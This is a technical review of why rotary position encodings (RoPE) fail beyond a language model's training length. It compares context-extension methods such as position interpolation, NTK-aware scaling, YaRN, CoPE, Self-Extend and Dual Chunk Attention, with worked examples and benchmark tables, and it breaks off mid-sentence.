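Their argument starts from 1 − cos(θr), which measures how well a pair with frequency θ separates distance r from distance zero. This contrast grows with distance until the pair has made half a turn, at r = π/θ, and then shrinks, so two different distances can have the same contrast. If the relevant tokens lie at most W positions back, raising θ increases the contrast at every relevant distance as long as θW ≤ π. The best frequency without ambiguity is therefore π/W, and tasks with longer dependencies favour lower-frequency pairs.

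Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie tested this on artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers, made of blocks of equal length. All numbers in a block shared a hidden value of +1 or −1, plus random noise, and a two-layer attention network had to predict the number 16 positions back. As the blocks lengthened from 32 to 2,048, the frequencies that the network used fell in inverse proportion, staying close to 3.02 divided by the block length. The theory predicts π divided by the block length. Larger models trained on generated school mathematics problems also used lower frequencies when the problems required more steps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all frequencies contributed about equally before training, but the low ones dominated afterwards. The pattern was much the same for mathematics problems and general instructions.

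If the data determines which pairs a model uses, the training length does too, because it limits the distances that can matter. *LeRoPE* (2026) summarises later work which found that the RoPE base and the training length together determined where the heavily used band of pairs lies. Rotation could be turned off at inference for the slowest pairs, below that band, with little loss in performance.

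Another experiment shows why training on short text may not settle how a model should handle long text. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie gave a small network eight pairs of items and labels, and trained it to return the label of a pair in the middle. That pair was always the same number of positions back, so attending to the middle and attending to a fixed distance fitted the training data equally well. On sixteen pairs, the unmodified network attended to the fixed distance. With all positions halved, it attended to the middle. Which behaviour is correct depends on the task.

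Position interpolation should therefore work when related tokens move further apart in proportion to the length of the text. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie argue that natural language roughly fits this pattern. They cut the same text into tokens of different sizes and found similar curves for how much information tokens share at each distance. This evidence is indirect, because they varied token size rather than document length. By contrast, adding more problems to a list of separate arithmetic problems does not move related tokens within each problem further apart. On such lists, interpolation let Llama 2 7B answer some problems past its 4K training length, but it also lowered accuracy at shorter lengths.

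These experiments changed the training data and measured the result, so they show that the data affects which frequencies a model comes to use. They did not show that different data would cure a language model's collapse. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports a related observation from attention maps. A RoPE model trained to copy text found its place partly through a position pattern, which broke up once the copied position passed the training range. The model had learned a shortcut that works only at the lengths in its training data.

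### Outputs that change with length

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, look for the cause in the model's output. They trained small transformers on random sequences of up to 10 zeros and ones, then tested them on sequences of up to 50. Models trained to predict the average of the sequence worked well at longer lengths when they had no position signal. Those trained to predict the number of digits failed past 10 with every position scheme, and their error grew roughly with the square of the extra length.

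The correct average always lies between 0 and 1, but the correct length of a long sequence is a number the model never had to produce in training. Du and colleagues changed the target from the length to one divided by its square root, so that the answers for long sequences fall within a narrow range. The same kind of model then stayed almost exactly right up to a length of about 35, so the range of outputs was at least part of the problem for this artificial task.

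Language modelling is different, because the vocabulary of possible next tokens is the same at every length. Du and colleagues therefore measured something looser. They gave a model the last l₁ tokens of a text and then the last l₂, with both lengths between half the training length and the full training length, and compared the two predictions p and p′:

misalignment = −Σ p′ ln p − Σ p ln p′

Across seven models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with log-perplexity at 16K tokens, compared with 0.62 for the training loss. Du and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. The sample is small and mixes models with and without context extension, which could lower both the measure and the perplexity. When the two predictions are identical, the measure equals twice their entropy rather than zero, so a model can get a better score just by being more confident.

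They also added the measure to the training loss as a penalty. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B at 4K tokens, using a RoPE adjustment called CLEX, and tested it at 8K. After 200 steps, a small penalty lowered perplexity from 6.12 to 5.88 on one collection of books and from 7.45 to 7.35 on PG-19. On PG-19, perplexity with the small penalty had been slightly worse after 50 and 100 steps, and a penalty five times as large raised it to 8.21. Scores on LongBench-E, a set of tasks on long documents, rose by two to three points. Although this is an intervention, the effect was small and CLEX had already adjusted the model's positions, so the result does not show that misaligned outputs cause the collapse. An unmodified model with wrong rotation angles would also give different predictions for long and short versions of a text, so misalignment may often be a symptom.

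### Changing one part of the model at a time

Hu and colleagues compared several of these causes in models that all had 345 million parameters and a training length of 8K tokens, varying the position signal and the type of attention separately. Some of the models use HoPE, which rotates only the fast pairs, so the slow pairs never reach new angles. The table shows accuracy on finding one hidden fact, scored token by token with the correct earlier part of the answer supplied. The last column gives the average change in attention entropy between 8K and 32K, where the paper reports it.

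| Attention and position signal | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary, RoPE with YaRN | 100 | 99 | 92 | 44 | – |
| Ordinary, HoPE | 100 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 1.66 |
| NSA (sparse), HoPE | 89 | 61 | 25 | 9 | 0.22 |
| HiLS (sparse), HoPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.15 |

With ordinary attention, replacing RoPE with HoPE turns a sudden collapse at 16K into a slower decline, as one would expect if unseen angles cause the sudden failure and dilution causes the gradual one. YaRN also restores much of the accuracy without retraining, but it changes both the rotation angles and the sharpness of attention, so its success can't be credited to either alone. Wang and colleagues slowed the rotation without sharpening attention, which is a cleaner test of the angles' effect.

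To test dilution, Hu and colleagues sharpened attention in the HoPE model as the text grew, again without retraining. This cut the change in entropy at 64K from 2.64 to 1.31 and restored some of the lost retrieval accuracy.

Limiting dilution is not enough if the model attends to the wrong text. Like HiLS, NSA restricts each query to a fixed number of text blocks, and its entropy barely changes with length. Yet its accuracy at 32K is 25 percent, compared with 100 percent for HiLS. Hu and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of blocks. As the text grows past 8K, NSA ranks the block with the answer first much less often, while HiLS continues to find it.

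Correct rotation angles don't guarantee that a model will make correct choices either. Tang and colleagues designed Jet-Long so that every rotation stays within the range the model saw in training, but they point out that this constrains only the position encoding. The hidden vectors a model computes from a long text may still differ from those it computed in training.

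## Can the position signal be rescaled to fit a longer text?

RoPE rotates the i-th pair of coordinates in every query and key by θ_i radians per token. Rescaling methods reduce θ_i so that a pair covers the same angles over a long text as it did over a shorter one in training. This takes a few lines of code and does not change the weights. The methods differ mainly in how much they reduce θ_i for each pair.

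The example from the last section works for all of them. It has a training length L of 4,096 tokens, a text of 16,384 tokens (so s = 4), d = 64 components and a base b of 10,000. Pair i, numbered from 0 to 31, turns 10^(−i/8) radians per token, which is 1 for pair 0, 0.1 for pair 8 and 0.000133 for pair 31. Only the nine pairs from 23 to 31 reach new angles at 16,384 tokens.

### Dividing every frequency by s

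Position interpolation slows all pairs equally:

θ_i′ = θ_i / s

This is the same as numbering the tokens 0, 1/s, 2/s and so on. Chen and colleagues at Meta published the method in June 2023. Shortly before their release, they learned that a developer who posts as kaiokendev had described the same idea in a blog post and used it to extend Meta's LLaMA models from 2K tokens to 8K.

In the example, pair 31 now turns 31 degrees over 16,384 tokens, as far as it used to turn over 4,096. All nine slow pairs stay within their trained range. The fast pairs, which had no such problem, also slow down, so pair 0 now turns 0.25 radians between neighbouring tokens instead of 1.

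This matters for previous-token heads, which rely on the fastest pairs. Before the change, neighbouring keys were one radian apart in pair 0, so the pair's contribution fell to cos(1), or 54 percent of its maximum, one token away from the best match. After the change, they are only a quarter of a radian apart and the contribution falls to 97 percent, so the head hardly distinguishes the best match from the tokens beside it. The best match also moves from one token back to four, because a phase of one radian now corresponds to a distance of four tokens.

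Position interpolation works poorly without fine-tuning. On PG-19, Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.10 for LLaMA 7B after interpolating to 8K and 112.13 after interpolating to 16K. Both are far better than the unmodified model's perplexity at those lengths, but keeping only the last 2K tokens does better still, at 7.20. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on long text, the interpolated models' perplexities fell to 7.12 and 7.05. kaiokendev had popularised the trick with a fine-tuned model, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, and warned in its model card that the code works on a pretrained model but the results "will not be that good" without fine-tuning. Position interpolation is therefore mostly useful as a starting point for long-text fine-tuning.

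### Raising the base

A few days later a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed slowing the pairs unequally, in a post titled *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to the theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail from a low-dimensional input, such as a position, unless the encoding of that input contains high frequencies. From this, bloc97 inferred that position interpolation harms the model by removing the high frequencies. The method itself is a change of base, which the theory only motivates.

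A larger base leaves pair 0 alone, since b^0 is 1 for any b, and slows each later pair more than the one before. To keep the slowest pair within its trained range, its frequency has to fall by a factor of s. The slowest pair is i = d/2 − 1, so the new base b′ must satisfy

b′^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s

which gives

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

In the example, b′ is 10,000 × 4^(64/62), or about 41,800. Pair i slows by a factor of s^(2i/(d−2)), which here is 4^(i/31). The factor is 1 for pair 0, so a head that looks one token back keeps its sharpest pair unchanged. It rises to about 2 for pair 16 and exactly 4 for pair 31.

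bloc97 tested LLaMA 7B, without fine-tuning, on 40 prompts of more than 12,000 tokens from the GovReport collection, and published the results as a graph. Perplexity rose much less than with position interpolation, and bloc97 concluded that the model needed no fine-tuning at all to read 4,096 tokens. The comparison set the NTK factor to 8 and the interpolation factor to 4, on the grounds that these gave the same increase in length.

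The mismatch between 8 and 4 arises because the method pushes some pairs slightly past their trained range, so s must be larger than the intended extension, as Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) note in *YaRN*. In the example, pair 23 covered 313 degrees in training. With s = 4 it slows by a factor of only 4^(23/31), or 2.8, so it leaves its trained range at about 11,500 tokens instead of 16,384. To keep it in range up to 16,384 tokens, a user would have to set s to 4^(31/23), or about 6.5.

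The same calculation for LLaMA 7B, which has 64 pairs per head and a training length of 2,048, gives 8.4 for a fourfold extension. That is close to the 8 that bloc97 used. It also predicts roughly where each setting should fail. The pairs should begin to leave their trained range at about 3,200 tokens for s = 2, 5,000 for s = 4, 7,900 for s = 8 and 12,400 for s = 16. Peng and colleagues measured perplexity for all four settings on ten mathematical documents from Proof-pile, where the unmodified model scores 4.05 at 2K:

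| NTK-aware scaling, no training | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 4.08 | 5.97 | – | – | – |
| s = 4 | 4.27 | 3.84 | >10 | – | – |
| s = 8 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.24 | >10 | – |
| s = 16 | 5.23 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 6.85 | >10 |

Each setting works up to about the predicted length and then fails. This is good evidence that unseen angles in the slow pairs cause the failure, since nothing else in the model changes at that point. The factor in the name of an NTK-scaled model is therefore a poor guide to the length of text it can handle.

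### Letting the factor follow the text

Every row of that table gets worse at 2K as s rises. A fixed factor charges short texts for an extension they don't need. Dynamic NTK, which emozilla proposed on Reddit in 2023, computes the factor from the current length ℓ instead:

s(ℓ) = max(1, ℓ/L)

It then computes the base from s(ℓ) by the formula above. In the example, the base stays at 10,000 up to 4,096 tokens, then rises to about 20,500 at 8,192 and 41,800 at 16,384. Any rescaling method can use the same rule, a technique Peng and colleagues call dynamic scaling.

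Increasing the scale factor s during text generation causes a complication. Software normally stores the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If RoPE has already rotated the stored keys, they keep their angles from the old frequencies when s increases, while the new query is rotated using the new frequencies. The angle between a key and the query then no longer depends only on the distance between their tokens. Peng and colleagues recommend storing the keys before rotation and rotating them again whenever s changes.

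Peng and colleagues' data don't support their claim that Dynamic NTK works "exceptionally well" on models with no fine-tuning. The experiment they cite compares dynamic versions of position interpolation and YaRN on one government report, and doesn't include Dynamic NTK. In their main comparison, NTK-aware scaling with the factor set to ℓ/L scores 5.97 at 4K and more than 10 from 8K onwards because, as explained above, a factor equal to the extension is too small. For LLaMA 7B, the factor would need to be closer to (ℓ/L)^1.5. With that change, the method should match the better entries in the table, which are 3.84 at 4K and 4.24 at 8K.

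### Treating the pairs in bands

YaRN, which Peng and colleagues built from another of bloc97's proposals, sorts the pairs by how many turns they complete in training. For pair i that number is

r_i = L · θ_i / 2π

Pairs that turn many times have met every angle, and the model uses them to order nearby tokens, so YaRN leaves them alone. Pairs that never complete a turn get the full slowdown of position interpolation. In between, YaRN blends the two with a weight γ that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as r goes from α to β:

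θ_i′ = (1 − γ_i) · θ_i / s + γ_i · θ_i

γ_i = 0 if r_i < α, 1 if r_i > β, otherwise (r_i − α)/(β − α)

Peng and colleagues found by experiment that α = 1 and β = 32 suit the LLaMA models, and they advise tuning both values for other model families. With these values, pairs 0 to 10 in the example don't change, pairs 23 to 31 slow by a factor of 4, and the twelve pairs between them slow by intermediate amounts. The table shows the factor by which each method divides the frequency of five pairs.

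| Pair | Tokens per turn, originally | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 63 | 4 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 16 | 628 | 4 | 2.05 | 2.61 |
| 24 | 6,283 | 4 | 2.92 | 4 |
| 31 | 47,117 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Pair 24 shows why YaRN's nominal factor is accurate and NTK-aware scaling's isn't. The pair covered 235 degrees in training. Over 16,384 tokens, it covers the same range under YaRN, but under NTK-aware scaling it covers 321 degrees, which takes it outside the trained range.

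The second part of YaRN sharpens attention. It divides every attention score by a temperature t before softmax, with

√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

For s = 4 the right-hand side is 1.139, so the scores increase by 30 percent (1.139² ≈ 1.30). In practice the software multiplies the rotation values by 1.139, which scales both queries and keys by 1.139 and needs no change to the attention code.

This formula is empirical, not derived from theory. Peng and colleagues ran LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and fitted a curve to the values that gave the lowest perplexity at each s. On 896 documents of 16K tokens, the best value varied little between documents or between early and late parts of a text. They found that the same values suit Llama 2 fairly well, and suggest that the constant may be partly universal. This suggestion is a guess, because all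 of these models come from one developer and share a base of 10,000.

### What the methods achieve without training

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on the same ten Proof-pile documents. In the table, s is the length divided by LLaMA 7B's training length of 2K, so the 2K column shows the unmodified model. "Bands only" is YaRN without the temperature, a method bloc97 had released earlier as NTK-by-parts.

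| Perplexity, no training | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 4.05 | 3.90 | 6.18 | >10 | >100 |
| NTK-aware | 4.05 | 5.97 | >10 | >10 | >10 |
| Bands only | 4.05 | 3.71 | 4.11 | 5.79 | >10 |
| YaRN | 4.05 | 3.67 | 3.65 | 3.33 | 3.45 |

Comparisons within a column are the safest, because Peng and colleagues cut each document to the length under test, so scores at 2K and 32K cover different text. For the same reason, 4.05 is only a rough guide to how the unmodified model would score on the most recent 2K tokens of a longer passage.

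YaRN performs best at every length. It differs from "bands only" only in the temperature, and the gap between them grows from almost nothing at 4K until "bands only" collapses at 32K. This suggests that changing the frequencies accounts for most of the improvement at small scaling factors, while at large ones LLaMA 7B also needs sharper attention. The result fits the view that new angles and diluted attention both contribute to the failure.

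Whether position interpolation or NTK-aware scaling does better depends on the setting. At matched factors, interpolation does better at 4K and 8K. At s = 8, NTK-aware scaling does better, scoring 4.24 at 8K while interpolation exceeds 10 at every length, including 2K. In a blog post, EleutherAI, the research group that helped develop YaRN, calls the comparison mixed and says NTK-aware scaling does better on longer sequences without fine-tuning.

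The table also matches the scaling factor s to each text length, which a user can do only with dynamic scaling. With s fixed at 16, YaRN's perplexity at 2K tokens rises from 4.05 to 4.61, and NTK-aware scaling's rises to 5.23. Position interpolation's exceeds 100, so a model that could read 2K tokens well before scaling no longer can. YaRN's increase at short lengths is smaller, but it persists in newer models, as the rise in Qwen3-8B's perplexity within its training length showed.

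### Searching for the factors

The formulas above have one to three adjustable numbers, but each of the example model's 32 pairs could take its own factor. LongRoPE (2024) searches for these factors. According to *CoPE*, it tries out sets of factors and keeps those that give the lowest perplexity. The search runs the model many times but never changes its weights, so it requires no training. The LongRoPE paper reports an eightfold extension without fine-tuning. The context of more than 2 million tokens in its title does require fine-tuning, and Gelberg and colleagues list LongRoPE among the methods that need fine-tuning to make meaningful use of distant text.

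Choosing factors by perplexity can produce a model that fails to retrieve information from far back in the text. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model with an unsuitable base can lose this ability while its perplexity stays low. A search based only on perplexity can't distinguish such a model from a good one. It may even favour the worse model, because most next tokens depend mainly on recent text, so factors that work well for nearby tokens score well. The formulas share this risk, since YaRN's temperature also comes from a perplexity fit.

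DPE (2025), short for dimension-wise positional embeddings manipulation, in effect applies position interpolation separately to each group of RoPE dimensions. It estimates the length up to which each group remains effective, then compresses that group's position numbers to fit. In the reported experiments, this takes Llama 3 8B from 8K to 128K tokens with no training, although someone has to measure the effective lengths for each model first.

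All of these methods give every head the same factors. *AdaRoPE* shows, with experiments and theory on simplified retrieval tasks, that heads with different roles need different frequency ranges and scaling factors. If that holds in full-size models, a single schedule is always a compromise between heads that attend to nearby positions and heads that attend by content. AdaRoPE learns the frequencies and factors for each head, so it requires training. LongRoPE's search could be extended to find separate factors for each head with the weights frozen, but there would be many more possible combinations.

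### Damping the slowest pairs

The slowest pairs cause trouble, so CoPE reduces their rotation instead of stretching it. Llama 3 8B, with a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8K, has 64 pairs per head, and 29 of them never complete a turn in training. CoPE argues against a sharp cut that sets all 29 frequencies to zero. The attention score, as a function of distance, is a sum of cosine waves. Removing every wave below a frequency threshold adds an error that oscillates and shrinks only in proportion to 1/distance, so distant tokens pick up spurious scores.

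CoPE therefore fades the slow pairs out gradually. Pairs faster than a threshold θ_start keep their frequency, and slower ones have it multiplied by a weight

w(θ) = ½ · [1 + cos(π · (θ_start − θ)/(θ_start − θ_min))]

where θ_min is the lowest frequency. The weight falls smoothly from 1 at the threshold to 0 at the slowest pair.

CoPE's reported gains are large, but they come from models trained with it. The researchers trained on long text with a 64K-token context, once with ordinary RoPE and once with CoPE, and added YaRN at test time for longer inputs. On the summarisation tasks of HELMET, a benchmark of realistic long-document tasks, CoPE scored 32.4 at 256K and ordinary RoPE scored 9.1. The scores were already 30.9 and 11.1 at 64K, which is within the training length, so much of the advantage can't come from better extrapolation.

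The example suggests why the formula alone isn't enough for a finished model. If θ_start is the frequency of pair 23, the first that never completes a turn in training, then pair 24 keeps 82 percent of its speed. Over 16,384 tokens it makes 2.1 turns, compared with 0.65 in training. Pair 31 stops completely, so it reaches no new angles. But the pairs just below the threshold reach as many new angles as they did without the formula, and only retraining or a second rescaling can prevent that.

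### Does rescaling have to fail?

Gelberg and colleagues argue that no rescaling can extend a model reliably without further training. They say any such method must slow the low-frequency pairs to keep their angles within the trained range, and that this shifts the attention of content-matching heads at long distances. They conclude that developers should remove the position signal after pretraining.

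The argument begins with the pairs that don't complete a turn in training. Gelberg and colleagues say these exist even at long training lengths, and give an example with a base of 10,000, 64 components per head and a training length of 32,000 tokens. They count at least five such pairs, but the formula for θ_i gives two, pairs 30 and 31. Their point still holds, since many real models have more, including Llama 3 8B with 29.

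From there they derive that each such pair must slow by at least s. This is correct if the pair may not reach any angle it missed in training, but some pairs don't need so strict a condition. Pair 23 in the example covered 313 of the 360 degrees in training, so leaving it unscaled exposes the model to 47 degrees of new angles. Slowing it by a factor of 4 avoids those angles but changes its phase at every distance. The minimum slowdown also applies only to methods that change frequencies, not to those that give distant tokens position numbers from the trained range.

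The claim that content-matching heads rely on slow pairs has good support, including the measurements on Gemma 7B. It is less clear that slowing those pairs harms them. A formula from *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, which CoPE restates, offers one way to check. Suppose that a matching key equals the query plus random noise, and that an unrelated key is independent of it. If the components have standard deviation σ, the matching key's expected lead at distance Δ is

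2σ² · Σ_i cos(Δ · θ_i)

A larger sum means that content stands out more clearly. For the nine slowest pairs of the example, which YaRN and position interpolation both slow by a factor of 4, the sum can be at most 9:

| Distance in tokens | Unmodified | Slowed by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 8,192 | −1.1 | 3.3 |
| 16,384 | −2.8 | 0.7 |

Beyond the training length, the unmodified pairs lower a matching key's attention score, and slowing them makes them raise it again. By this measure, compression repairs long-range content matching. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* similarly concludes that models designed for longer contexts require a larger base, and so slower pairs.

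However, the first row supports Gelberg and colleagues. At 2,048 tokens, well within the training length, the lead rises from 3.3 to 8.5, because a match at that distance now looks like a match 512 tokens back. The model learned its weights with the smaller lead, so a head that used to balance a strong nearby match against a weaker distant one may now attend more to the distant one. The formula doesn't show how much this matters, because it treats all pairs as equally important and real heads don't.

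The direct evidence comes from two small experiments. In the first, one content head of Qwen2.5-0.5B shifted under YaRN, but the shift isn't necessarily harmful, because the comparison is with an unmodified model that is itself unreliable past its training length. The second experiment is more informative. It compared a model using YaRN at up to twice its training length with the same model reading only the most recent tokens. Both kept perplexity flat and both failed to retrieve facts from far back, so YaRN's good perplexity there came from nearby text.

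*Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) partly supports the broader idea. It compares several rescaling methods and finds that a model extrapolates better when its attention patterns stay close to those at the training length, and that it makes more retrieval errors when its attention is spread over many tokens. It also finds that continued training on longer texts reduces this spread. These results don't show that the patterns must change so much that retrieval fails.

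Other results in Gelberg and colleagues' paper are hard to explain by a single unavoidable cause. They trained a half-billion-parameter model and tested it at twice its training length on three RULER tasks, with 500 trials per task. The scores are percentages.

| Method, no long-text training | Several facts, several questions | One fact among many keys | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
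| Unmodified RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |

All three methods slow the slowest pair by the same factor of 2, so that slowdown can't explain why their retrieval results differ. Position interpolation differs from the others mainly in how it changes the fast pairs, which suggests its main problem is lost local precision. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN differ in the middle pairs and in temperature, and one of these differences must explain the gap between 19.4 and 0.5 on the second task.

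The scores don't prove that the rescaled models found distant facts. At twice the training length, a model that could use only the most recent half of the text would still find about half of the facts, if the test spreads them evenly. The same caution applies to the needle test on SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model. YaRN scored 48.3 percent at twice the training length, about what reading only the recent half would give, while NTK-aware scaling scored 29.8 percent and position interpolation scored zero.

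Larger extensions distinguish between the two explanations. Hu and colleagues' small RoPE model, trained at 8K tokens and run with YaRN, found a hidden fact 92 percent of the time at 32K and 44 percent at 128K. If the facts were evenly spread, a model that read only the last 8K tokens would find the hidden one about 25 and 6 percent of the time. The scoring was lenient, but the model did retrieve facts from beyond its training length, with slowed low-frequency pairs and no further training.

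*LeRoPE* summarises a finding that supports the same conclusion. A trained model loses little when its slowest pairs stop rotating, which is the most extreme compression possible. Any damage from compression is probably in the middle of the range, in pairs like 24. At a distance of 2,048 tokens, that pair has turned 117 degrees in the unmodified model, which lowers the score of a matching key. After a fourfold slowdown it has turned 29 degrees, which raises the score. A rescaling method has to slow such pairs to keep them in range at 16,384 tokens, but the weights that use them were trained on the old angles.

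## Can the model reuse positions it saw in training?

Rescaling puts tokens at fractional distances, but training covers only whole-number distances from 0 to L − 1, where L is the training length. Several methods therefore use only whole numbers. They keep exact positions for the tokens just before the current one and give each group of distant tokens a single position number, so every distance stays within the trained range.

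These methods keep a separate key and value for every token, and each token receives its own attention score. Tokens in a group share only the position number that sets their RoPE rotation. Reusing position numbers therefore avoids unseen rotation angles but doesn't reduce attention dilution.

### Self-Extend

The best-known method of this kind is Self-Extend, from *LLM Maybe LongLM*. Its main step is floor division, which divides each token's position by a group size G and rounds down. With G = 2, the positions become 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, and so on. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has a training length of 4K tokens, this change alone kept PG-19 perplexity only a little above its normal level up to 8K tokens with G = 2, 16K with G = 4 and 32K with G = 8. Beyond those lengths, the distances between positions again exceeded the trained range, and perplexity rose sharply.

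Floor division blurs the order of nearby tokens by giving them the same position number. Suppose G = 2 and a head attends one position back. Token 4 has the number 2, and tokens 2 and 3 both have the number 1, so the head attends to both instead of only token 3. Token 5 also has the number 2, so the head attends to tokens 2 and 3 and misses token 4, the previous token.

Self-Extend avoids this by computing two sets of attention scores. Keys within a neighbour window of w tokens keep their exact distances, and keys further back use the group numbers. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the distance that RoPE encodes is

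r′ = m − n, if m − n < w

r′ = ⌊m/G⌋ − ⌊n/G⌋ + w − ⌊w/G⌋, otherwise

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last two terms in the second line join the two ranges. Without them, a key w tokens back would appear only w/G away, closer than most of the neighbour window. The nearest w tokens use up w of the L trained distances, and each remaining distance can serve G tokens, so the longest text that fits is

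(L − w) · G + w

For Llama 2 with w = 1,024 and G = 8, this gives 3,072 × 8 + 1,024, or 25,600 tokens.

The practical limit is often lower, because models get little training on large distances. In a sequence of L tokens, distance r occurs L − r times. For Llama 2, a distance of 2,048 occurs 2,048 times per full training sequence and a distance of 4,095 occurs once. *LLM Maybe LongLM* therefore recommends using only half of the range. For a text of ℓ tokens, the rule is

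w + (ℓ − w)/G < L/2

For Llama 2 to read 16K tokens with a window of 1,024, the length formula gives a group size of 5 and the rule gives 16. The paper's tests on long documents used 16.

Later measurements by Tang and colleagues support the rule on one model and contradict it on another. For Llama 3 8B at 128K with a window of 1,024, the smallest group size that fits, 19, scored 14.6 percent on RULER. A group size of 32, which uses less of the poorly trained range, scored 31.9 percent. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest size that fits is 5 and the rule requires at least 9, but a size of 5 beat 8 by three to four points at 64K, 96K and 128K. How much of the trained range is usable seems to depend on the model, so users have to test it.

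On PG-19, Self-Extend with G = 8 kept the perplexity of the Llama 2 chat model between 8.8 and 9.4 from 4K to 16K tokens, while the unmodified model's perplexity exceeded 1,000 at 6K. With Self-Extend, Mistral 7B retrieved a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text at every depth tested, in texts of up to 24K tokens. The method does not depend on RoPE. MPT-7B-chat, which has a training length of 2K, instead uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Self-Extend cut its perplexity at 8K from 196.0 to 11.6.

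If the group size is larger than the text, every token outside the window gets the same distance. This special case is ReRoPE, which Jianlin Su proposed in 2023.

### Dual Chunk Attention

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, share the numbers out differently. Dual Chunk Attention cuts the text into chunks of c tokens, with c smaller than L, and numbers the keys from 0 to c − 1 afresh in each chunk. The number of the query depends on where the key is:

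- For keys in the same chunk, the query uses its own place p within the chunk, so distances are exact.
- For keys in the chunk just before, it uses p + c, but never more than L − 1. Distances are exact for queries in the first L − c places of a chunk and too short for later ones.
- For keys in any earlier chunk, it uses L − 1.

The table shows how the two methods differ on a text of 12 tokens when the model's training length is 8. It gives the distance from the last token, token 11, to each token. Self-Extend has a window of 4 and a group size of 2, and Dual Chunk Attention has chunks of 4.

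| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-Extend | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dual Chunk Attention | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neither method produces a distance above 7, the largest in training. Self-Extend preserves the overall order of the text but gives neighbouring tokens the same distance. Dual Chunk Attention keeps neighbours apart, but it gives tokens in different chunks the same distance and can reverse their order, as when token 3 appears closer than token 4. In a book-length text, all chunks except the latest two appear equally far away, so RoPE alone does not distinguish a passage in chapter 2 from one in chapter 20.

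An and colleagues tested the parts separately on texts of 8K to 32K tokens. With attention only inside each chunk, perplexity stayed very low, but the model could not retrieve a hidden number from another chunk. Treating all other chunks as distant improved retrieval at 12K tokens but raised perplexity sharply, probably because it treats the first token of a chunk as L − c positions away from the token just before it. That distance is 1,024 for Llama 2 with chunks of 3,072 tokens. Handling the previous chunk separately gave both low perplexity and accurate retrieval.

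Their PG-19 results use sliding windows, so the 4K column is the baseline of reading only recent text.

| Model with Dual Chunk Attention | 4K (unmodified) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.87 | 7.67 | 7.64 | 7.89 | 15.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.24 | 5.18 | 5.21 | 5.30 | 5.59 |

An and colleagues stress that the 7B model's perplexity rises by only 0.02 between 4K and 32K. The method does prevent a collapse, since the unmodified model's perplexity exceeds 100 from 8K onwards. But compared with perplexity at 4K, the added text lowers it only slightly up to 16K and not at all at 32K. The results are better for Llama 3 70B, whose training length is 8K. Its perplexity was 5.16 at 8K, 5.14 at 32K, 5.21 at 64K and 5.45 at 192K.

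The model can reach distant text despite these flat curves. Llama 2 13B with Dual Chunk Attention retrieved the hidden number every time, at every depth, in texts of up to 18K tokens. In longer texts, it first failed when the number was near the beginning.

### Group sizes that change with distance or length

A fixed group size, like a fixed rescaling factor, can lower accuracy on texts shorter than the length it was chosen for. With G = 32, Self-Extend scored 84.5 percent on RULER at 8K with Llama 3 8B, while the unmodified model scored 91.5. A user can switch the method off for texts within the training length, but a text of 16K tokens would still get a grouping meant for 128K.

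Several later methods vary the grouping, on the assumption that a model needs finer position information about near tokens than about far ones. *Extending LLM Context Window with Adaptive Grouped Positional Encoding* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaGroPE, in which the number of tokens that share a distance grows with the distance.

*SELF* (Dang, Thoppay and colleagues, 2025) also uses larger groups at greater distances, but group size follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. At small distances, the group size stays constant. The largest reported gains over Self-Extend are 12 percent with a Qwen model on L-Eval, a set of long-document tasks, and 6.4 percent with Llama 2 7B on summarisation tasks.

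LaMPE, from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LaMPE*, asks how much of the trained range a text of a given length should use. They ran Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on PG-19 texts of 4K to 64K tokens and squeezed each text into position ranges of different sizes. For short texts, perplexity first fell and then rose as the range grew, so the best range was smaller than the training length. For long texts, a larger range was better, up to about three quarters of the training length. The best range m followed an S-shaped curve, which they fitted with

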